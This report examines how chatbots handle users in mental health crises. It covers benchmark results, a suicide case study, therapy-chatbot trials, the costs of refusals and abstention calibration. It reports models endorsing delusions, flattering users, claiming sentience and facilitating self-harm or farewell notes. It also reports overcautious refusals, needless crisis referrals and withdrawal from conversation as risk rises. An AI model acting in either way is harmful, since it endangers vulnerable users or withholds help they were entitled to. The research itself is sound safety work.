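Because the user's messages stay fixed, the researchers could change how much of the earlier conversation the model was given. With 350 more messages before each stretch, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Not every log goes back that far, so the two rates cover somewhat different sets of conversations. But in a regression that controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, every 100 extra messages added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusional replies and took about 4 points off the rate at which the model discouraged harm. Length itself seems to make replies worse, apart from the effect of earlier bad replies.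 Short tests can therefore miss risks to the heaviest users, who have long histories.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models on the same scripted conversation of 30 messages, in which a user in the early phase of psychosis moves from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The models' responses followed four distinct patterns over time, each of which could cause harm in a different way.

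### What newer models still get wrong

The largest test of recent models comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more lifelike.

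The worst failures have become rare. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and those models put users in touch with human support much more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But the newest models still vary widely. A person in a manic episode could be many times more likely to get a harmful reply from one than from another, and would have no easy way of knowing.

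Most of the remaining failures happen when a model treats a crisis as a practical task. Recent models still write fiction about suicide when the details suggest that the story is about the user, and they occasionally help with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, came across a real example while working on the study. According to Axios' *Study*, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for the friend, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. Transluce considers such fiction a grey area, which seems reasonable because writing about suicidal feelings may also help some people.

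Harmful replies often include something helpful. A reply may urge the user to seek support and still supply the farewell note. According to Axios, this is better than older systems, which more often supplied the harmful material without expressing concern. But it makes replies harder to grade. A test that checks only for a hotline number will pass such a reply, and a test that checks only for harmful content will score it the same as one that expresses no concern. Nobody has shown how much including a hotline number reduces the harm.

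DelusionEval compares companies in more detail, using models from the first half of 2026. The last column has the replies that users originally received, mostly from GPT-4o.

| Share of replies that | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 | Original chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorse a delusion | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% | 85.4% |
| Misrepresent the chatbot as sentient | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% | 81.1% |
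| Show romantic interest | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% | 90.8% |
| Facilitate self-harm | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Discourage self-harm | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion, yet three in ten of its replies did not discourage self-harm when the test called for it. Grok 4.20 facilitated self-harm as often as the original chats had. An earlier study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London similarly found that Grok advocated a simulated patient's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. Some companies have therefore made open encouragement rare in their models, but a deployer who picks a model on price cannot assume that its maker has done so.

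The zeros in the table are uncertain because they come from about 200 replies, in 21 stretches of conversation from five people. In a test this small, a model with a true rate of 0.5% would still score zero more than a third of the time.

The results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, show why counting harmful statements isn't enough. The model flattered users less than any other in the test and endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies, which would put it among the better ones. But it also discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, the lowest share of all. A model that says little of consequence can score well on harm and still fail to respond to an emergency when someone is in danger.

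In DelusionEval, only 5.4% of replies were outright refusals, and another 6.5% included a disclaimer. The team had picked most of the conversations because they had gone badly for someone, so the models usually replied without refusing or adding a disclaimer in conversations where holding back might have been worthwhile.

### How far to trust the scores

All three of the larger tests use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. For SIM-VAIL, the researchers compared the model's scores with 491 ratings from 27 clinicians, who did not know which chatbot had written a reply or how the model had scored it. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users at 4.14 out of 5 on average. Their ratings of the chatbots' replies had a correlation of 0.49 with the model's scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

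The University of Oxford calls this "substantial agreement", which overstates it. But clinicians who rated the same reply agreed with one another even less, at 0.41. With human ratings this noisy, a scoring model that always matched the average clinician would reach only about 0.64. If two clinicians often differ on whether a reply is harmful, p has no single correct value for that reply, however well a system estimates it.

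The results may also be biased towards Claude. A Claude model played most of the users in SIM-VAIL, a Claude model was rated safest, and one referee noticed that Claude seemed to rate its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them. This probably inflated Claude's lead somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2 conversations in 90 and 516 in 720, because the Claude and GPT judges' scores correlated at 0.9.

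DelusionEval's judge matched human labels 77.9% of the time, which is accurate enough to show that Grok endorses more delusions than GPT-5.4, but not to take a figure of 1.2% at face value. Moore and colleagues chose cut-offs to keep false alarms low, so the judge probably missed some cases of every behaviour, including the good ones.

The tests also differ from the products people use. Most evaluators reach a model through the version for software developers, which lacks the memory of past chats that an app may have. When Moore and colleagues replayed the conversations to GPT-4o, it gave delusional replies at a rate of 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original chats, most of which were with the same model. Much of this gap arises because the team had chosen stretches in which the original replies were bad, and a second attempt will usually be less extreme. The rest may come from features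 of the app that the replay leaves out. Transluce directly compared the apps and developer versions of newer models and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer.

None of these rates measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use. SIM-VAIL's users are designed to push towards trouble, and the University of Oxford warns against reading the results as frequencies. Transluce built many of its users as difficult edge cases, and DelusionEval drew on people who took part because something had gone wrong. *SimAI* (2026), which tested three models with 42 simulated users, likewise cautions that its results describe how models behave with simulated people, not what happens to patients.

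### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

The best-documented real cases are deaths. One is unusually informative because the family found the full record of the conversations and had no stake in a lawsuit. This account follows NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

Sophie Rottenberg was a public health policy analyst in Washington, D.C. She quit her job in 2024 and spent the summer travelling, including a climb of Kilimanjaro. By autumn she was looking for work and complaining of anxiety and poor sleep. Her parents, Laura Reiley and Jonathan Rottenberg, attributed this to the job hunt. Around Thanksgiving she used the word depression for the first time. In early February 2025 she died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, at the age of 29.

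Rottenberg had been seeing a human therapist, but her therapist, parents and best friend did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend looked through her laptop and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had been using as a therapist named Harry. The log runs to nearly 1,800 pages, and Reiley has shared it with NPR.

ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing the risk, and that these tools do not make that connection. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time, and to direct people to crisis lines and to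 people they trust. Other bereaved families have sued, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, but Rottenberg's parents decided not to. Reiley, a journalist, has instead been telling the story publicly and pressing the industry to change.

Reiley believes that her daughter came to depend on the chatbot and that it kept her from opening up to other people. That claim would hold even if every reply in the log were kind and sensible. Rottenberg had a therapist, a close friend and attentive parents. If Harry gave her enough relief to get through each day without confiding in any of them, that relief did harm.

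But the same facts fit another explanation. People concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. Rottenberg may have decided early on to tell nobody, and written to ChatGPT because she did not see that as telling somebody. If so, the chatbot had little influence on her silence and may even have been some comfort. Reiley's explanation would be somewhat more plausible if the log showed that she stopped confiding in people when the conversations began, but the log cannot show what she would have done without ChatGPT.

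A safer conclusion is that this was a missed opportunity. Her intentions were on record in one place for months, while people who could have acted on them knew nothing. It is also unknown whether a message to one of those people would have saved her, but it would have given them a chance to help. No check of single replies would have caught the problem, since a recommendation to call 988 is what most such checks look for.

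### Why nobody knows the harm per wrong answer

H is the average difference between how people fare after a wrong answer and how they would have fared after a right one. Simulations produce many wrong answers, but they can't measure H because no real person receives those answers. Case reports describe a real person and what happened to them, but they can't measure H either, because they don't include a similar person who got a better reply.

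Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots built on language models, according to SmarterArticles. They catalogued 22 types of harm, but found that it is still unclear how often false statements, bias and flattery occur and how they affect users.

Counting published cases is not much help in judging whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate, because so many people use them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would die by suicide within a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. If it raised or lowered the rate by 5%, there would be 3,600 more or fewer deaths. The published cases might look much the same either way, because a death after months of conversation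 leaves a log and a grieving family, while a suicide that a chatbot prevented usually leaves no record.

It is also hard to tell whether chatbots cause delusions, since people entering a manic or psychotic episode may start talking to a chatbot for hours because they are already unwell. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* cites evidence that a disproportionate share of the people in reported cases were having their first episode of psychosis. This could be because chatbots trigger psychosis in some vulnerable people, or because families and doctors blame the chatbot mainly when there is no earlier diagnosis to blame. In the logs, chatbots repeatedly agreed with delusions. Clinicians have good reason to think that such agreement makes delusions worse, so chatbots probably contributed in at least some cases, though how much and in how many people is still unknown.

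A randomised trial could in principle settle the matter, but deaths are so rare that it would have to be enormous. If a safer way of replying prevented a fifth of suicides among ordinary users, a trial would need about 4 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. Among people with a 1% yearly risk of suicide, it would need about 35,000 in each group. The largest companies have that many users and could introduce a change for some of them before others. They would also need to link accounts to what later happened to the users, which would require consent and raise serious privacy problems. Measuring whether people told somebody or contacted a service after the conversation would be much easier, though these are only rough stand-ins for harm.

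In the meantime, a deployer has to set H by judgement, and should not use a single value for all errors. The published SIM-VAIL study separates failures that are nearly always serious, such as enabling self-harm, from habits such as reassurance, whose effect depends on the person and on repetition. It proposes hard safeguards for acute risks and gentler correction for the habits. Neither group is safe to ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enabling a suicide does 10,000 units of harm and happens in one of every 10,000 replies to people at risk, while feeding someone's dependence does 5 units and happens in one of every five. The expected harm is 1 unit per reply in both cases. A company that nearly eliminates the first kind of failure may still have half of the expected harm left, in replies that each seem pleasant when read alone.

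## What is lost when the system does not answer

A, the loss from abstaining, has also been a placeholder. A deployer who treats not answering as the safe option assumes that a good answer would have helped little and that being turned away does little harm. Clinical trials give a rough estimate of the benefit. The harm is harder to estimate because most of the evidence comes from interviews and simulated conversations.

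### How much good a chatbot can do

The best-known result in favour of chatbots comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, an app that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a generative model. They published the results in NEJM AI in March 2025. According to The Mental Elf's independent appraisal, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the trial enrolled 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

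The team measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. For anxiety and worries about weight, Therabot's advantage at four weeks was about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which is conventionally considered a large effect.

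Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users of the chatbot, Therabot. Some of that improvement would have happened without it, since scores in the waiting-list group fell by more than half as much as users' scores. Only the difference between the groups can be attributed to Therabot, and that was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. Clinicians regard a fall of 5 points as meaningful for a patient. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than that, but the difference between the groups was smaller than 5 points.

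The difference between the groups may also overstate Therabot's benefit, because participants knew which group they were in and people who expect to improve tend to report that they have. C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a brief from a Dartmouth research centre, calls for a future trial in which the comparison group gets some other active help.

Trained staff also read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. Participants who used the app sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, which is still about one correction for every eight users. Michael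 Heinz, the study's first author, warned that no generative system was ready to work in mental health without human supervision.

Pooled results are more modest. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 18 chatbot trials with 3,477 participants. The meta-analysis found a Hedges' g of −0.26 for depression and −0.19 for anxiety. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so −0.26 means that the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 60% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit peaked at around eight weeks, and neither condition showed a substantial effect at three months.

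*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, covers 20 trials of generative chatbots only. It reports an effect of −0.21 for depression, which was not distinguishable from zero under a stricter statistical method, and no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen trials had a high risk of bias and two had a low one. Few followed people for more than three months, and most reported little about safety.

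How much a chatbot appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of studies of university students, found effects of about −0.4 on both depression and anxiety when the comparison group got little or nothing. In two comparisons with another conversational program, it found no reliable advantage, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a large one. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from having something to write to at all.

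A waiting list is often the right comparison for estimating what is lost when a chatbot does not answer, though researchers usually consider it weak because it can't show which part of a treatment works. Nearly three-quarters of Therabot's users had no medication or therapy at the time, and Dartmouth notes that use rose at times such as the middle of the night. If someone writes at 3 a.m. and has nobody else to turn to, the realistic alternative to an answer is no help at all. For someone with a therapist and a close friend, the chatbot probably adds less.

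### From supervised apps to general-purpose chatbots

Few people in distress use anything like Therabot, which was trained on dialogues that experts selected and took more than 100,000 hours of human work to develop. Its makers don't expect its trial results to carry over to the companion apps that people already use. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes them as saying that such apps "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

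*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested the question directly in a small trial that randomly assigned 147 adults to a generative therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT, or no intervention. Over three weeks, the ChatMind group was supposed to complete nine structured sessions, and the ChatGPT group nine conversations about whatever was bothering them, as if with an AI therapist.

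Compared with no intervention, PHQ-9 scores improved by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two did not differ significantly on any measure. More people finished the course with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). These results agree with an earlier study, cited by Suhas and colleagues, in which general-purpose models corrected biased thinking better than dedicated therapy chatbots on 67% of the dimensions tested.

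The result is encouraging for general-purpose chatbots, but it isn't strong. The groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two chatbots, which is nearly as large as the benefit. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from either chatbot. Kuta and colleagues also excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition, and their participants talked to ChatGPT on a schedule, which most people don't do.

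Longer studies have had mixed results. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. According to Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, about one woman in eight has symptoms of depression around the time of birth. A chatbot offered to all mothers can therefore lower the average only slightly, and some mothers will never open the app. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, found that an AI intervention increased students' positive feelings and that loneliness fell faster than in the control group over a semester. This is some evidence that AI support does not always isolate people, at least among students who are mostly well.

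These trials provide the least evidence about the messages that systems are most likely to decline. They measured symptoms of depression and anxiety, and they were far too small to show whether a chatbot prevents suicides. A good answer in a crisis could do much more good than an improvement of a few points on a questionnaire, or a chatbot could be the wrong source of help altogether. The student meta-analysis includes a warning against treating its results as evidence that chatbots are sufficient for crisis care.

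Trials also measure the effect of weeks of conversation, whereas an abstention withholds one reply. If each of Therabot's roughly 260 replies to the average user contributed equally to the benefit, withholding one would reduce the benefit by about 0.4%. But if a refusal on the first day led one user in ten to give up on the app, it would reduce the average benefit by a tenth, or 26 times as much. A therefore depends largely on how people react to being turned away.

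### How people experience a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people in the United States about refusals by language models and interviewed 16 of them. They were 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used language models for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal while doing so. The study counts as a refusal any failure to engage in the way the user could expect from the context, including a change of subject.

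Participants rated real cases of refusal from news stories and Reddit on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave the refusals an average of 4.07, almost exactly the midpoint, and users gave them 3.64. With so few participants, that gap could easily be due to chance. Together, the two groups expected the refusals to have better long-term effects (4.07) than short-term ones (3.49). The ratings were close to neutral even though these cases were probably worse than the typical refusal, since people mostly post about refusals that upset them.

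The interviews, with six users and ten professionals, are more useful for showing how refusals do harm. Tang and colleagues divide the experience of being refused into five phases, beginning before the refusal.

| Phase | What users described | What participants proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectations | A man who had come to see ChatGPT as a friend was angry when it limited what they could talk about | Explain the limits at the start, and list warning signs of harm as a medicine label does |
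| Trigger | A remark about tolerating alcohol less well with age met a refusal to give medical advice | Ask what the person means, and judge the level of risk in steps |
| Wording | Blunt refusals felt shaming, and changes of subject felt evasive | Put the limit down to the system, and let the person keep writing |
| Referral | Advice to see a doctor felt patronising, and a crisis line raised fears of a visit from the police | Suggest local services and let the person choose between them |
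| Aftermath | One user understood the reason but still felt that nobody could help | Check in later and ask whom the person has contacted |

Several of these complaints concern how the system behaved before the refusal. A chatbot that acts as a warm companion for months and then switches to a stock phrase hurts users more than one that was never intimate. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that testing whether a model declines the right requests misses much of the harm. The same words could do far more harm in one product than in another.

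Users also took refusals as a judgement on themselves. One woman felt shame when ChatGPT told her a topic was inappropriate, but felt better about the companion app Replika, which apologised and said it was still learning how to discuss the subject. This suggests that abstaining out of uncertainty hurts users less than refusing because of a rule. But a company that presents a rule as uncertainty misleads its users, and they may notice. The same woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because at least she could tell what was happening.

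Professionals worried most about people who already felt hopeless. One said that such a person would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another pointed out that therapists also upset clients when they have to break confidentiality over a suicide risk, but can often repair the relationship afterwards. A chatbot cannot do this if it ends the conversation.

Six users are far too few to show how common any of this is. They also volunteered, and people with a bad experience to report are more likely to volunteer. The study gives good reasons to think that A is above zero for some people, but it does not estimate the average.

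### Withdrawing as the risk rises

A system can also turn someone away without refusing, by letting the conversation end. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, looked for this in OLMo-2-32b, a model with public training data and code. They recruited 43 volunteers, 40 of them mental health professionals and three still in training. Each volunteer played several fictional clients, who revealed seven risk factors for suicide one message at a time, each in a different order. The factors included hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and a stay in a psychiatric hospital. After every reply, the volunteer recorded whether it contained certain elements of good practice.

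Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support. It named a specific service in 41% of replies and invited the person to keep talking about the problem in only 14%. By the seventh message, it was 16% as likely to offer that invitation as it was at the start. When the seventh message was about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%.

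As the conversation went on, the model's replies became less likely to leave room for the user to keep talking. Failure to detect the danger does not explain this decline, because the replies also became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

The experiment did not separate risk from conversation length. Each message added a risk factor, and there were no equally long conversations about something harmless, so the model may offer fewer invitations late in any conversation. The experiment also tested only one model, from early 2025, so its rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. And a reply with no invitation doesn't stop anyone from writing again, although a little discouragement may be enough to deter a person who already feels like a burden.

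Clinical evidence contradicts the fear that talking about suicide will plant the idea, a fear that might lead designers to make a model avoid the subject. Judd and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Dazzi and others, which found that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Hofstra and others, which found that treatments that address suicide directly reduced both attempts and deaths.

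If asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts, the low loss assigned to it in the earlier table of actions is reasonable. The harm is mostly awkwardness or irritation, which can still drive people away if the system asks every night.

The evidence has two limits. It comes from people who answered questions from a clinician or researcher, usually someone who could act on the reply, and the same question from a chatbot may have a different effect. The evidence also concerns only asking about suicide and treating it. It does not support discussing methods, helping with a farewell letter or agreeing that life is not worth living, so a deployer can follow the evidence and still refuse to do these things.

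### When caution gets in the way of treatment

Suhas and colleagues argue that a model's habits can look safe and still undo a treatment, even when the model keeps talking. Their main example is prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recounts the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. The therapist says little while the patient does this, perhaps just asking how strong the distress is. Soothing the patient too early interrupts the process and reinforces the habit of avoiding the memory.

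Four models replied as the therapist at 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions. Three other language models scored the replies, partly by comparing them with reference replies from a model trained on the therapy. In one case, where a client was reliving a car crash, the reference reply asked for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 122B instead reminded the client that they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath.

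Most of the evidence comes from 175 moments with signs of a worsening state but no immediate danger.

| Model | Acknowledged distress | Suited the therapy | Followed the protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Almost all the replies were warm, so a test of empathy would have missed the problem. The scoring models flagged 274 cases in which a reply brought crisis lines or emergency services into the exercise for no good reason. Gemini accounted for 139 of these and Claude for two. In another 49 cases, Gemini treated the memory as a current emergency, an extreme form of over-triage. It told a client recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. GPT-OSS-20B gave 20 empty or nearly empty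 replies, 16 of them in these 175 moments.

The paper's most dramatic result is that scores for following the protocol fell sharply when the client was in imminent danger, with two models scoring zero. This rests on six scenarios, and the paper gives two different scores, 0.72 and 0.33, for how well Claude's replies in them suited the therapy. It is also unclear why a model should stick to the protocol at that point, since a human therapist might well stop the exercise.

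A second experiment used cognitive restructuring, in which a therapist helps someone challenge an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. All four models did well on 146 ordinary exercises, scoring between 0.93 and 0.96 overall. The researchers then made 29 harder versions by adding a statement such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to a problem about, say, housework or sleep. GPT-OSS-20B fell to 0.74 and often left the exercise unfinished. Claude fell to 0.84, mainly because the scoring models flagged added safety material in 31% of its replies, up from 0.7%. Qwen and Gemini hardly changed and added no safety material, which the researchers call robust.

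Claude lost marks partly because it disobeyed the instructions, which told the models to leave out crisis resources unless danger was imminent. The evidence on asking about suicide suggests almost the opposite judgment. When a client disclosed thoughts of self-harm, Claude acknowledged this, did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety, which is close to what a careful therapist would do. A model that ignored the disclosure and went on to discuss the housework would be missing a possible emergency. The result therefore measures whether models follow instructions more than whether they cause clinical harm. GPT-OSS-20B's unfinished exercises are a clearer failure, because they gave the client neither the treatment nor a check on safety.

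The scores are unreliable. The three scoring models agreed only weakly on whether a reply suited the exposure therapy, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 0.52 on this measure and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because GPT-5.4 judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. On whether a reply gave false reassurance, agreement was no better than chance. No clinicians checked the scores. The study also didn't test the same models without safety training, so it can't show that this training caused the failures, though its title implies that it did.

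The exposure results are a useful warning for anyone building an app to deliver that therapy, but they apply less to a general-purpose chatbot. Someone who describes an assault to ChatGPT at night is usually not partway through a planned exercise, and no therapist is there to bring them out of it. In that setting, reminding them that they are safe now may be the right response. How much a person loses from a cautious reply depends on what they are using the system for, and the deployer often has more information about that than the model does.

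### Whether a refusal sends people to better help

Those who favour caution can reasonably reply that a person who gets some relief from a chatbot may never look for better help. Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes this happened to her daughter. If a refusal would have led such a person to tell a friend or a doctor, even a sound answer did harm, and A was negative.

Most of the professionals in Tang and colleagues' interviews supported referring people to human care, even though they knew some would feel abandoned. One reasoned that nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's words, so deferring to a human is the best default. One of the users had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

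The case for refusing so that people will see a clinician depends on how many do so because of the refusal. Suppose that seeing a good clinician is worth ten times as much as the chatbot's answer. If being turned away does no harm in itself, refusing is better when more than one in ten people see a good clinician because of it. If being turned away does as much harm as the answer would have done good, the threshold rises to one in five.

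A referral can accompany a full answer, so only the people who seek professional help because of a refusal count in its favour. Some would have gone to a professional anyway, as many of the AI users in KFF's poll did, and others cannot go. Tang and colleagues note that users often turned to a language model because they distrusted professional care or could not get it, and a refusal sends them back to that same care. The case for refusing is strongest for people who could get good help but are putting it off. A chatbot can seldom tell who these people are, although it could ask.

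In Tang and colleagues' interviews, a few people described what they did after a refusal. The man near the hospital calmed down and decided that the system had its reasons. Another user let the matter drop. A third, who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance as well as mental health support, took the questions to Gemini and found that it would help, though with less depth. Three accounts are too few to estimate how common each reaction is. Deployers could find out much more easily, because they can see whether people rephrase the request, leave or come back. They could also run a randomised test comparing refusals with answers that include a referral, and ask consenting users whether they contacted anyone.

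People who are refused an answer may switch to another system, and the wide gaps between models in DelusionEval suggest that the next one may be worse. Suppose a careful system would give a harmful reply to 1% of some group of requests, and a careless one would do so for 20%. Refusing these requests reduces the number of harmful replies only if fewer than 5% of the people the careful system turns away ask the careless one instead.

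## Whether a model can tell when not to answer

Abstaining prevents harm only when the withheld answer would have been wrong. Suppose a system would get 100 of every 1,000 replies wrong. If it withholds 200 at random, it avoids about 20 errors and discards about 180 good replies, and the remaining replies are still wrong 10% of the time. If it could identify every wrong draft, it would withhold only those 100. Real systems fall between these extremes, depending on how well they estimate the chance that a draft is wrong.

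Researchers often measure a model's ability to tell when not to answer with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The easiest signal to collect is the model's stated confidence, which the deployer gets by asking it to add a rating such as "high" or "80%" to its answer. The deployer can do this with any model, including one rented from another company. But the model generates the rating the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the answers it rates "80%" are right 80% of the time.

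A deployer can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small open models with multiple-choice questions, comparing it with a signal that takes less computation, the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. On difficult reasoning questions, the self-check was much better at separating Qwen-7B's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.886, versus 0.555 for average probability). On questions that target common misconceptions, it was worse for TinyLlama (0.363 versus 0.562), which was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably rate it as correct when asked to check, and misconceptions about mental illness are common.

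Another signal is disagreement between repeated answers. Suppose the system asks a model ten times how long an antidepressant takes to work, and groups the answers by meaning. If sₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy of the answers is

E = −Σ sₖ ln sₖ.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy E is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, E is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. The drawback is that the system has to write ten answers to deliver one.

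A probe instead uses the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads a message. It is a small statistical model trained to predict from those numbers whether the answer will be right. Running it adds almost no computation to a reply. But it needs many past answers that somebody has marked right or wrong, as well as access to the language model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a closed model usually lacks.

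*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy with a probe on four small open models. On trivia questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 for entropy and from 0.75 to 0.89 for the probe, and the better signal depended on the model. Entropy's weakness was clearest in a Qwen model, which gave the same answer every time to many of the questions. Those answers had zero entropy but some were wrong, so no entropy cut-off could separate the wrong ones from the right ones. The probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score, and combining the two signals usually worked better than using either alone.

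This weakness matters most to a deployer who wants a very low error rate. When Ministral answered biomedical questions, no entropy cut-off brought the error rate below 15% unless the system declined to answer almost all of them. Adding the probe made lower error rates possible, but on the hardest medical questions it did not reliably improve on entropy alone, probably because a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

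All of these tests used short questions with a known answer, and it is unclear how well the signals carry over to a conversation about someone's life. Entropy would be high if ten replies to the same message were all kind and acceptable but differed in meaning, and zero if all ten endorsed the same delusion.

### Turning a score into a guarantee

None of these scores is a value of p, so a deployer still has to find out how often answers with a given score are wrong and set a cut-off accordingly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to do this that works with any score.

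The deployer first collects a calibration set of past questions not used to build the system. The model answers them all, and someone marks each answer right or wrong. For each possible cut-off, the deployer counts the answers that would have passed and calculates their error rate. Because that rate comes from a limited sample, the deployer adds a safety margin. The system then uses the most permissive cut-off whose error rate, including the margin, stays within the chosen limit.

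Suppose that 400 answers pass a cut-off and 12 of them, or 3%, are wrong. A simple formula for the margin is

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of answers that passed and δ is the chance of being misled that the deployer will accept. With δ = 5%, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so the true error rate could be as high as 9.1%. An exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives about 4.8%. If the limit is 5%, this cut-off therefore passes under the exact method and fails under the simple one. A deployer who compares many cut-offs needs a further correction, because one of them may look good by luck.

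Models can answer fewer questions under a stricter error limit. One of the seven models that Dong and Shinnou tested, Llama 3.1 8B, got 27% of a set of common-sense questions wrong when it answered all of them. With the exact method, it could answer 77% of the questions under a 15% limit, 61% under a 10% limit and 39% under a 5% limit. For some models, the procedure often found no acceptable cut-off. A 1% limit requires at least 299 accepted answers without an error, however good the model is.

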